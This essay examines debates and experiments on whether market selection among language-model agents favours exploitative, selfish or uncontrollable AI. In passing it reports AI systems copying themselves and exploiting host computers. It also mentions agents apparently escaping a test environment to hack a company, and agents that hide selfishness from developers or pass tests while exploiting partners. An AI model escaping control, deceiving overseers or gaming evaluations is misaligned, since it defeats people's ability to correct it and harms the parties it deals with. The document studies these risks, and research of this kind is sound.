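### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on evolvable AI

Three years later, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a related argument in *Evolvable AI* (2026) and explained more clearly when selection becomes dangerous. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with Maynard Smith. The three researchers call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends.

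In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction, whereas in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody sets the criteria.

Boudry quotes the paper at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, although he disagrees with it about how near the danger is. The paper's example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites, deception and arms races evolved in it. The paper's example of a system moving in that direction is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. The same process improves the system's ability to modify itself.

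Tierra is good evidence that selection among programs can produce exploitation without anyone designing it. It is much weaker evidence about a market, because its programs reproduced on their own and people didn't choose which ones survived. Boudry points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine still uses tests that people chose.

The broadest threat that Müller and colleagues infer is that people could lose control of AI. Farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of milk, which didn't make the animals harder to manage. People will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which could close the cognitive gap that lets them control it. Müller and colleagues think the danger could come well before AI exceeds human abilities, once systems are complex enough to evolve further complexity. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they also expect AI to change faster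 than organisms do, because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. In the same release, Szathmáry warns of a new "major transition" in which AI replaces or at least dominates humans.

Efforts to contain such systems could make matters worse. If software can spread without permission, any measure that stops most copies leaves behind the ones that got around it, as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit prompting, and of others that exploited weaknesses in host computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve. Self-copying would make an ecosystem possible, but it isn't evidence that ruthless copies would do best in one.

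The part of their argument about what happens after a model's release fits commercial agents best. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then favour whatever holds users' attention or evades filters, and a market may reward speed over safety. These later stages could restore traits that the developer removed. For example, a firm might write an aggressive prompt for an agent, find it profitable and pass it on.

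It is hard to say whether a market like this acts more like a breeder or an ecosystem, because each firm deliberately chooses its own agent but no firm chooses the resulting mix. Boudry counts people as breeders even when many of them choose independently. Müller and colleagues reply that even deliberate breeding can miss rare catastrophic failures. Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful, but in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* they call for measurable thresholds, so that a regulator could tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

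### What a tournament adds to the case

Hendrycks made his argument two years before the tournaments with Gemini and OpenAI models, so it doesn't depend on them. One could use the tournaments to support it in two ways, which require very different premises.

One way to make the case is to treat a tournament as an existence proof. Gemini's takeover at 75% shows that a model can multiply by exploiting trusting partners, even when nobody is selecting for exploitation itself. One clear case is enough if it wasn't a fluke, and game theory gives good reason to think it wasn't. The result matters outside the laboratory only if some real markets share the features that produced it: brief dealings, partners who start out trusting, and users who copy whatever earns most.

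The existence proof is modest, because theory already predicted that defectors would do well in such short matches. The tournament's new finding is that a commercial model worked this out from the stated odds and acted on it, while a competing model didn't. That is evidence against the view that training a model to be helpful is enough to keep it from exploiting others.

The tournament can also be treated as a forecast that the winning agents will spread, but this requires much more to be true. Success in the market has to depend on something like the tournament score. Real interactions have to resemble the matches in length and in the partners that agents meet. New versions have to keep the traits of the old ones, and developers must not correct those traits faster than competition spreads them.

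Even if we grant all of that, only one of the seven tournaments ended in a ruthless takeover, so as a group they wouldn't be grounds for predicting one. A forecast based on all seven would be that the outcome depends mostly on how long agents keep dealing with each other.

That suggests agents that exploit trust will become more common where dealings are brief and partners can't learn about each other, if users copy high earners. Willis and colleagues use their imitation model to make roughly this kind of conditional forecast. Such a forecast needs fewer assumptions about the whole economy, but it applies only to markets that meet its conditions.

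## The case that developers and users decide which agents spread

Users who copy high-earning agents could choose by some other standard, and so could the developers who supply the models. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, base their answer to Hendrycks on this point. They grant that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfish AI follows, because people decide which systems get copied. Boudry defended the argument again in *Domesticated, Not Feral* (2026), a commentary on a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They published a reply, and he answered it in *What Does AI Want?*, where he explains that he condensed the commentary from *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

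### Selection by people and blind selection

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because Lewontin's conditions apply to both. Boudry and Friederich agree that they do, but object that his evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where nobody picks the survivors. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources leaves more offspring in almost any circumstances. Farmers breed the animals they want more of, so a forecast of how a herd will change has to start from what the farmer wants.

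Selection can also be more or less blind. Boudry and Friederich use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which a population's position shows how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection. AI development differs from the textbook case partly because engineers can replace a whole design at once, while animals usually differ only slightly from their parents. AI companies also take ideas from their rivals, whereas animals mostly inherit from a few parents. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people with some foresight choose what to keep. Even if new variants arose at random, that choice would determine which ones spread.

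By this standard a tournament is a form of selective breeding, and its results show which models multiply when points are the only criterion. If the organisers had also penalised exploitation, the same matches might have produced a different population. But where firms judge agents by earnings alone, people will be selecting agents in much the same way as the tournament does.

### Why domesticated animals became tamer

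Dogs are Boudry and Friederich's main example. People often killed dogs that were aggressive towards humans, or kept them from breeding, so meek and obedient dogs left more offspring. The dogs met all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds became the opposite of selfish.

Boudry and Friederich think people decide which AI models to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove systems that show signs of selfishness, deceit or a desire for dominance, which would put those traits at a disadvantage. A Human Progress article makes the same case, predicting that companies will react frantically when chatbots encourage suicide or entice people to leave their spouses.

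Boudry and Friederich note that breeders deliberately selected pit bulls and rottweilers for viciousness towards other animals or towards people other than their guardians. An army could likewise select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against treating "domesticated" as another word for "safe".

The exploitative agents in the tournaments resemble these guard dogs. An agent that cheats suppliers can be perfectly obedient to the firm that runs it, and the firm may value it for both qualities. The domestication argument therefore works better against Hendrycks's fear that AI will turn on people in general than against the narrower prediction that agents will take advantage of their trading partners. Ruling out the narrower prediction would also require showing that principals don't want such agents, or that somebody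 stops them.

Breeders can change a breed without intending to. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and the breed changes as a by-product. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, attributes the effects of domestication partly to deliberate selection and partly to unintended consequences of human propagation. A firm that keeps and copies its most profitable agent is selecting unconsciously in Darwin's sense. If the agent was profitable because it cheated, the firm helps cheating spread without having chosen it.

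Biologists also disagree about what domestication is. Boudry and Friederich use the common criterion that people control the animals' reproduction. By that criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Lord, Larson and colleagues argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (2025) that domestic species arose through more varied interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. Calling AI domesticated therefore settles little. A forecast has to establish how much influence people have over which agents spread, and how they use that influence.

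### Many breeders with different aims

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, anyone can copy and modify it. Hobbyists, competitors and ordinary users then affect which versions spread. Boudry answers that breeding usually had no central control either. Thousands of people, often with no plan, produced the medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. He adds that when people select for different aims, as they have with dogs, it should be harder for any single type to take over.

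This is a good reply when the selectors have different aims, as dog owners did when they wanted animals for many kinds of work. But firms that use agents to buy and sell all want to earn money. If a thousand firms each kept their most profitable agent, they would push the population in one direction without any coordination.

Boudry accepts that people may breed agents for bad purposes, such as holding users' attention regardless of the harm. He compares these people to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. That distinction helps in deciding whom to regulate, but it is less useful for predicting whether such agents will become common, because a cheated supplier loses the same amount of money whether or not anyone intended the cheating.

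### Competition in aviation and nuclear power

Competition doesn't have to lower standards. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete for passengers partly on their safety records and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They say nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting the accidents, although critics once predicted that rivalry between providers would erode safety.

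They stress that competition had this effect because consumers, regulators and courts penalised unsafe conduct. But unsafe conduct harms different people in the two industries. Airline passengers die in crashes, so they have a reason to choose a safe airline. People who live near a reactor are at risk whether or not they buy its electricity, so they depend on regulators. An agent's trading partners are more like the reactor's neighbours, because the agent cheats them and not the firm that chose it. Consumer choice alone would therefore protect them less well than it protects passengers.

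AI may also be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can cause harm in many ways. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with many uses will also face many tests and rules, and they see no reason why these would favour selfishness. That is plausible, but even many tests may not check how an agent treats its trading partners.

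Developers also understand little about what happens inside their models. Boudry and Friederich argue that this doesn't make selection blind, since breeders bred successfully for centuries without knowing about genes. But some potato varieties turned poisonous, probably because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene. People can thus fully control reproduction and still produce a trait that nobody wanted.

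### What it would take for AI to go feral

A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates again. For Boudry and Friederich, the AI equivalent is software that copies itself without human supervision. Blind selection would also require the copies to differ, pass on their differences, and compete over many generations for resources such as computing time and money. Most computer viruses, for example, spread without evolving because their copies are all alike.

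Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems in this state would be dangerous, and can't rule out that someone will release them by mistake or deliberately set up a Darwinian contest. Biology offers some support for both the worry and the reassurance. *Getting Back to Nature* cites feral populations as proof that domestication is not always one-way, but notes that it can also leave organisms poorly equipped for the wild.

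Boudry goes further in his later essay and finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very unlikely. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

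Readers of *What Does AI Want?* replied that a system of OpenAI agents had already broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents went well beyond their task, which counts against Boudry's remark that AI systems sit idle until someone asks them for something. They were still not feral in his sense, which would require them to leave varied copies of themselves and compete over generations.

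Even if people lost control of AI systems, the systems' evolution might not be blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent systems would plan their own successors. Natural selection would then be the wrong model, although people might be no safer.

Ruthless commercial agents could become common without copying themselves, because firms could copy the profitable ones. The dispute over feral agents is therefore mainly about how bad things could get, and less about whether tournament winners will spread through markets.

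### The published reply to Boudry

Müller and two colleagues open their reply with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, and Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

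Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, but allows for a stricter rule where a technology might do catastrophic and irreversible harm. This exchange concerns what governments should do while they are uncertain, so neither side's position is evidence about which agents will spread.

Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can miss rare failures. They expect that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand how the systems work inside. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure, but a million uses would produce about 100 failures. Boudry accepts that developers may have to judge by behaviour, and answers that dog breeders did the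 same for millennia. However, a breeder's mistake affects only one litter at first, while every copy of a model has the same flaw from release.

Boudry uses chess to dispute the trio's claim that selection for cognitive capacity will make AI harder to manage. Programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and the machines now play far better than grandmasters but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a commercial agent may have access to money and to other companies' systems, so a more capable agent can also do more damage.

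### Whether deception counts as evolution

An intelligent agent might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich call this objection close to circular, since the agent would have to be selfish already. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, deceptive agents would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever responding effectively. If developers had an independent 10% chance of catching a deceptive line of agents in each generation, only about 12% of such lines would last 20 generations.

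The chances may not be independent, because a trick that gets past one test will probably get past similar ones. Müller and colleagues also reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it comes from training or from evolution. The system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make varied copies of itself.

Boudry doubts that language models deceive in the biological sense, in which deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. He thinks a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. On his account, models produce lies where a story calls for them because they learned from text by people, who often lie.

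That may be true of a chatbot. But if users copy a commercial agent that earns more by misleading suppliers, its spread depends directly on how well it deceives them, whether or not the model has goals of its own.

### Danger without selfishness

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state a third view in the title of *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026). They agree with Hendrycks that evolving AI is a threat, but reject his claim that it is a threat because evolution makes things selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues list them with Hendrycks among those who warn that AI may start to evolve in uncontrolled ways.

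If selfishness isn't what makes uncontrolled evolution dangerous, something else about it must be, and the rest of the debate suggests some possibilities. Boudry himself remarks that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to kill anyone. Selection can also produce traits that nobody selected for, as with the poisonous potatoes. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, for example, charging agents for the length of their output made them less accurate.

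So markets might still produce harmful AI even if Boudry and Friederich are right that they won't produce selfish AI. On the third view, a harmful trait could spread because it comes with something buyers like, such as a low price. A tournament match that measures only points against a partner would never reveal that effect.

### Four objections to the tournament inference

Boudry and Friederich wrote about natural selection in general, not tournaments, but their argument suggests why the four features missing from the basic tournaments should matter. Each missing feature raises an objection to drawing conclusions about markets from tournaments, and evidence could refute each objection.

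| Missing feature | Objection | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Partners hear about an agent's exploitation before they deal with it, and respond in ways that cost it more than it gained. | Exploitative agents keep finding partners who haven't heard, or partners hear and deal with them on the same terms. |
| Exit | Cheated partners leave, and the exploitative agent earns less as a result. | The agent replaces lost partners at little cost, or its partners have nowhere else to go. |
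| Oversight by principals | Principals restrict or replace agents that exploit others, even profitable ones. | Principals knowingly keep such agents for their earnings, or never learn how the agents earn them. |
| Retraining by developers | Developers remove exploitative conduct faster than customers' choices spread it. | New versions exploit partners as much as old ones did, or behave well in tests and exploit partners in use. |

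Reputation and exit let an agent's partners avoid one that exploits them, which can make exploitation unprofitable even if the agent's principal has no scruples. The two depend on each other, since a warning is of little use to a partner who has no alternative. The effects of oversight and retraining are less predictable, because principals and developers can use them to make an agent more aggressive as well as less.

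### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that selection could favour ruthless agents under some conditions, but they disagree on four questions about whether real markets meet those conditions.

1. **Which game does deployment resemble?** Gemini took over when matches were very short and many partners started out trusting. If agents mostly deal with each other for months, or face different payoffs, that result may say little about them.
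2. **Does bad conduct become known, and can partners avoid it?** Hendrycks expects agents with weak limits to break rules where nobody is likely to catch them. Boudry and Friederich's airlines, by contrast, had public safety records and passengers who could fly with someone else.
3. **What do principals reward?** Hendrycks thinks that rivalry will force firms and governments to adopt whichever agents are most effective. Boudry and Friederich expect consumer preferences, regulation and legal liability to count as well.
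4. **Do developers correct what sells, or amplify it?** Boudry argues that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive, and cites a claim that competition has pushed them towards better alignment, meaning models that do what people intend. Müller and colleagues think that the most useful systems will also be harder to control, in which case developers who follow demand would make the problem worse.

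## Whether selection still favours exploiters in other games

Gemini took over a tournament in which two agents met for 1.33 rounds on average. Other selection experiments have used very different games and had opposite results. Aggressive agents usually die out when two agents play each other for 1,000 rounds, but selfish agents take over most of the population when 64 anonymous agents share a resource.

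Willis and colleagues began the work on long matches in 2025, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated their experiment with newer models. The group games come from the 2026 imitation study by Willis and colleagues. In all three studies, the language models write strategies in advance instead of choosing moves one at a time. A model describes a strategy in ordinary language, a model turns the description into a program, and the program plays. This lets researchers read a strategy before using it and run hundreds of agents with little computing power, but the programs can't talk to each other.

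### Long matches between two agents

Zúñiga Bolívar tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another made the model criticise and rewrite its first strategy, and the third hid the game in a story, such as a negotiation over trade rules. Willis and colleagues, who designed these prompts, had to change a story about academics deciding whether to share their findings because Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The model did not refuse when the story was about commercial engineers.

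Each of the 12 agents in a population has an attitude, and before every match it draws at random one of the 25 strategies for that attitude. Selection therefore acts on the request for aggression rather than on the best exploiter among the 25 strategies. This resembles a market in which each user asks for their own aggressive agent. If users could instead copy one another's most profitable program, a better exploiter might spread.

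Neutral strategies mostly played like cooperative ones, so the most useful figure is how often aggressive agents took over the whole population. The ranges below cover the different models and prompts, in per cent of runs:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Noise | Expected by chance | Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Zúñiga Bolívar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 33 | 4–19 | 2–27 |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 33 | 15–37 | 14–40 |
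| 8 of 12 | No | 67 | 35–66 | 12–65 |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 67 | 41–63 | 52–77 |

Without noise, aggressive agents did no better than chance under any combination of model and prompt, even when they started with eight of the 12 places.

The length of the matches explains most of this. An agent that always defects against tit for tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 999, an average of 1.004 a round. Two tit-for-tat players each average 3. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies did almost as badly as the constant defector, averaging 1.08 against its cooperative strategies, which averaged 3.00 against each other.

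The aggressive strategies that did better were also less aggressive. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 2.82 against cooperative partners, up from 1.89, and their takeover rate rose from 2% to 23%. Willis and colleagues saw a similar improvement in ChatGPT-4o and attributed it to the rewritten strategies cooperating more. A takeover rate near 33% is therefore not alarming in itself, because the agents labelled aggressive may be playing almost exactly like the others.

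Zúñiga Bolívar warns that such rewriting could still make aggression more viable. The scores give this some support, since Claude's rewritten strategies earned slightly more than their cooperative partners (2.82 to 2.77). But those partners earned only about 0.2 points a round less than they did with each other, so the exploitation that survives in long matches seems mild.

### What happens when moves go wrong

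In the noisy matches, each player's move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, so at least one move went wrong in 19% of rounds. Noise raised the aggressive takeover rate for every model, prompt and starting mix of agents that Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

Starting from an aggressive majority, the rates with noise ranged from 52 to 77%, compared with 67% expected by chance. The paper counts two combinations above 67%, but its table has three, at 70%, 73% and 77%, all with Gemini models. With 500 runs each, chance could explain the 70% but is unlikely to explain the 77%. Most of the other rates were only a little below 67%. In most cases, then, noise removed much of the penalty for aggression but did not make aggression an advantage.

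Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to recognise. If a player breaks a long run of cooperation in a noisy match, the defection may have been an accident, so retaliation is harder to justify than in a match without noise, where the defection must have been deliberate.

Noise also hurts cooperators directly. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, and over a long noisy match they average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. In the 2025 experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round from each other without noise and 2.07 with it. Its aggressive strategies earned about the same from cooperative partners in both cases, 1.42 and 1.45. The cooperators' advantage with cooperative partners therefore fell from 1.57 points a round to 0.62.

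Deployed agents will often encounter noise, because a late delivery or a failed payment can look like cheating. The results from games with noise are probably the better guide to these agents.

### Games with larger groups

The imitation study by Willis and colleagues follows 512 users for 2,000 generations. Each user has one of six set-ups: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. The agents play in groups of 4 or 64, and the researchers used three games:

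- **Public goods game:** a player can keep 1 point or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the group, including those who gave nothing.
- **Collective risk dilemma:** everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. Players who don't contribute also keep 1 point, whatever happens.
- **Common pool resource:** players harvest a stock that regrows, like fish in a lake. If everyone is restrained, they take half of it and it grows back in full. If everyone harvests intensively, they take all of it in one round and nothing grows back.

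The players are anonymous. After each round they see how many others cooperated, but not which ones.

The table shows welfare at the end, where 0% is the worst result the group could have had and 100% is the best:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, everyone earns 1 point a round if nobody contributes and 2 points if everybody does. Players averaged about 1.65 points a round in small groups and 1.04 in large ones, where they earned barely more than if nobody had contributed.

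Selfish set-ups dominated all three games in large groups. A rerun with 16 games per generation instead of 4 produced almost the same welfare. In that rerun, selfish set-ups ended with about 90% of users in the public goods game, 91% in the collective risk dilemma and 80% in the common pool game.

In small groups, welfare was much higher even though selfish set-ups remained common, with about 60% of users in the public goods game and 81% in the collective risk dilemma. Many of these selfish strategies cooperated when doing so benefited them, and Gemini's were far more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the opening round. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, Gemini's selfish set-up spread to 87% of users in the common pool game with groups of 4, and welfare reached 94%, close to ideal. The spread of selfish instructions is therefore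 not by itself evidence that exploitation is spreading.

### Why the size of the group matters

When a player contributes 1 point in the public goods game, the game doubles it and divides the 2 points equally among everyone in the group. In a group of 4, the contributor gets 0.5 back and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, the contributor gets about 0.03 back and loses about 0.97. The group gains 1 point overall in both cases, but the contributor loses almost twice as much in the larger group.

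The other games become harder in a similar way. If one player in the common pool game harvests intensively in the first round while everyone else is restrained, the stock falls to 84% of its full size by the next round in a group of 4, but only to 99% in a group of 64. In the collective risk dilemma, a contribution matters only if it brings the group up to the threshold. If everyone else contributes half the time, this happens in 37.5% of rounds in a group of 4 and about 10% in a group of 64.

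Even in a group of 4, contributing loses a player 0.5 points each time, so it is worthwhile only if the others react to it. Pairs have an advantage here because a player of tit for tat punishes only the partner who defected. In a public goods game, players can punish only by no longer contributing, which also harms the members who did contribute. Players don't know who defected, so they couldn't punish only the defector even if the rules allowed it.

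The programs react only weakly to free-riders in large groups. Willis and colleagues printed each model's most typical collective strategy for the public goods game, and all three keep contributing as long as roughly half the group contributed in the previous round. They therefore keep contributing alongside one or two free-riders in a group of 4, and about 30 in a group of 64.

A stricter rule could make free-riding unprofitable even in a large group. If 63 players stopped contributing for good after a single defection, the defector would earn 2.97 points once and then 1 point a round, instead of the 2 points a round from full cooperation. But then one selfish agent could end cooperation for everybody, and large groups nearly always contain one. If a tenth of all users were selfish, about 66% of groups of 4 would have no selfish member, but only about 0.1% of groups of 64 would. Willis and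 colleagues point out that small groups of only collective agents earn more than others, so users copy them. Such groups almost never form when they need 64 members.

The comparison between groups of 4 and 64 is good evidence because the models, the population and the imitation rule stayed the same. The large-group result also appeared in a February 2026 version of the study, which used six mostly different models and a harsher imitation rule. Welfare in groups of 64 was 12%, 20% and 5%. The small-group result is less secure because, in the February version, an exploitative Claude set-up won the public goods game even in groups of 4, and welfare there was only 20%.

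### The number of agents in the population

Population size might also explain the difference, since the long matches used populations of 12 and the imitation study used 512. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this separately in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* by keeping six players in each game but drawing them from populations of different sizes.

Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. A fair share is 20 units, or 2 a round. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly that. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last.

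A group of one such Qwen agent and five such Gemini agents collects 118 units, 2 short of the target. If the risk of catastrophe is 90%, Qwen can expect to keep a tenth of its remaining 22 units, or 2.2, and each Gemini agent a tenth of its remaining 20, or 2. If Qwen had contributed 2 more units, all six agents would have kept 20. Withholding those units leaves Qwen 0.2 units ahead of its partners on average, but almost 18 units worse off than if it had contributed them.

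When these six agents are the whole population, they can copy only each other, and the 0.2 difference favours Qwen. Huynh and colleagues found that imitation in a population of six favoured Qwen and made groups less successful. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, a Qwen agent's missed payment affects every group it plays in, but many Gemini agents play in groups without a Qwen agent. Imitation then favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. This switch occurred in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

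A larger population therefore helped the cooperative model, which makes it unlikely that selfish set-ups won the imitation study just because it had 512 users. It also means that imitation doesn't always reward free-riders. However, the finding changed under weak selection and when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five models. Qwen's behaviour also wasn't quite exploitation, because it skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't.

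Whether people copy individual agents or whole teams may matter as much as the number of agents. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, in which agents' prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. A firm that runs several teams of agents and copies its best team would be selecting between groups. A firm that copies the top earner within a team might end up with an agent like Qwen.

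### The same model in both kinds of game

Zúñiga Bolívar describes GPT-5.4 Mini as the most cooperative of the four models. With the direct prompt, its aggressive agents took over in 2% of runs from an equal start. After rewriting, its cooperative agents took over in 70%. Yet in the imitation study, the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini spread further than any other set-up in two of the three games with groups of 64. In the rerun with 16 games per generation, it reached 66% of users in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk dilemma.

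GPT-5.4 Mini takes an instruction to be aggressive very literally, which could explain both results. In the long matches, its aggressive strategies cooperated in less than 3% of their moves, so their partners retaliated and both sides earned little. In an anonymous group of 64, retaliation hardly affects a free-rider, and an agent that almost never contributes saves the most. Willis and colleagues similarly attribute GPT's success in the large collective risk games to how often it defects. The two studies used different instructions ("aggressive" in one, "selfish" and similar words in the other), so this explanation is likely but untested.

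If this explanation is correct, GPT-5.4 Mini looked cooperative in the long matches because its aggressive strategies did badly in them. A developer who tested the model only in pairs would conclude that aggression had little chance of spreading, and would miss how it behaves in larger groups.

### How long selection would take

If users reconsidered their set-up once a week, 2,000 generations would take about 38 years. Even with daily changes, they would take five and a half years. Developers would replace the models many times in 38 years, so the final mixtures can't be a forecast for these particular products, and Willis and colleagues don't present them as one.

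The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, but selfish set-ups could become common much sooner. In the February version, seven out of eight users copied someone else's set-up in every generation. One exploitative set-up reached 75% of users in the large-group public goods game after an average of 14 generations, or about three months if each generation is a week. In the common pool game, only 4 of 100 runs reached that share within 200 generations. Real users would probably switch much more slowly because of brand loyalty and the cost of changing products, which the model leaves out.

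How strongly users respond to earnings also affects how many stay with collective set-ups. In groups of 64, these set-ups kept 23 to 36% of users, depending on the game, when users were a quarter as sensitive as in the main experiment, and 3 to 6% when users were four times as sensitive as in that experiment.

### Which deployments resemble which game

Two firms whose agents trade with each other every day are playing something like the long matches, although 1,000 rounds would take them almost three years. Agents that exchange computing time once a second would finish 1,000 rounds in about 17 minutes. Contract negotiations are less like the long matches, because two agents may negotiate only once or twice, which is closer to the conditions in which Gemini took over.

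For the large groups, Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that can handle only a limited number of requests. Each agent can flood the service to help its own user or hold back to keep it running for others. One agent's restraint makes almost no difference, and the other users can't see who is causing the congestion. But the operator often can, and may set a quota for each customer, which nobody in the simulated games could do. The prediction that selfish agents will take over therefore applies best to resources that nobody manages well, such as small websites that can't tell one automated crawler from another.

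A few departments whose agents share a computing budget are more like the groups of 4. They would probably also know which of them had used too much, which should make cooperation easier than it was in the study.

Many agents will play several of these games at once. A purchasing agent might deal with the same supplier for years while competing with thousands of strangers for delivery slots. Selfish instructions could lose money with the supplier but make money in the competition for slots. A user who saw only total earnings would copy whichever set-up earned the most. None of these experiments tested such a mixture of games.

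Open marketplaces don't fit any of the games well. Agents in them deal in pairs, so a cheated partner knows who cheated, but the cheater's next partner may be a stranger. Whether exploitation benefits an agent then depends on whether that stranger can learn about the earlier cheating.

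## Reputation and the freedom to leave a bad partner

A player that knows its new partner cheated someone else in its last deal can refuse to deal, ask for better terms or defect first. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when players help those who have helped others. It can work between players who meet only once, as long as each can find out how the other has behaved. Tit for tat, a form of direct reciprocity, works only if the same two players meet again.

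### How many partners need to know

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled indirect reciprocity in 1998 with a donor game. Players meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Donating raises a player's image score and refusing lowers it, and donors help only players whose score is high enough. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which this strategy holds out against free riders:

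qb > c

Here q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Suppose that nearly everyone donates unless they know that the recipient is a free rider. A player who donates loses c as a donor and gains b as a recipient, for a net gain of b − c. A free rider loses nothing, but receives b only from donors who don't know its score, for an average of (1 − q)b. Donating is better when b − c is larger than (1 − q)b, which simplifies to the condition q > c/b. If a donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 3, more than a third of donors have to know the recipient's score.

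The same reasoning works for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A constant defector gets 5 points from a partner who hasn't heard about it and 1 from a partner who has. If a share q of partners have heard, it averages 5 − 4q. An honest player gets 3, so defecting scores worse than honesty once more than half of partners know. That matches grim trigger's threshold for the chance of another round, because both depend on how likely the defector is to face punishment the next time it plays. In principle, reputation could have made up for the short matches in which Gemini took over.

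Vallinder and Hughes note that players are less likely to know a new partner's reputation when the population is large or each player has few contacts. Image scoring is also vulnerable because, when free riders are absent, players who would help anyone earn as much as those who would refuse a known free rider. If players who help anyone become common, free riders can return. Later models fix this by judging a refusal according to who was refused, so that a player can turn away a free rider and keep a good reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight such norms, known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable.

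These norms work best when everyone agrees about who has a good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites 2018 work by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, who found conditions in which the leading eight become unstable because players have private, noisy information and reach different judgements. Agents would disagree less if they shared a public review page than if each kept its own notes on past partners.

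### What happens when partners can leave

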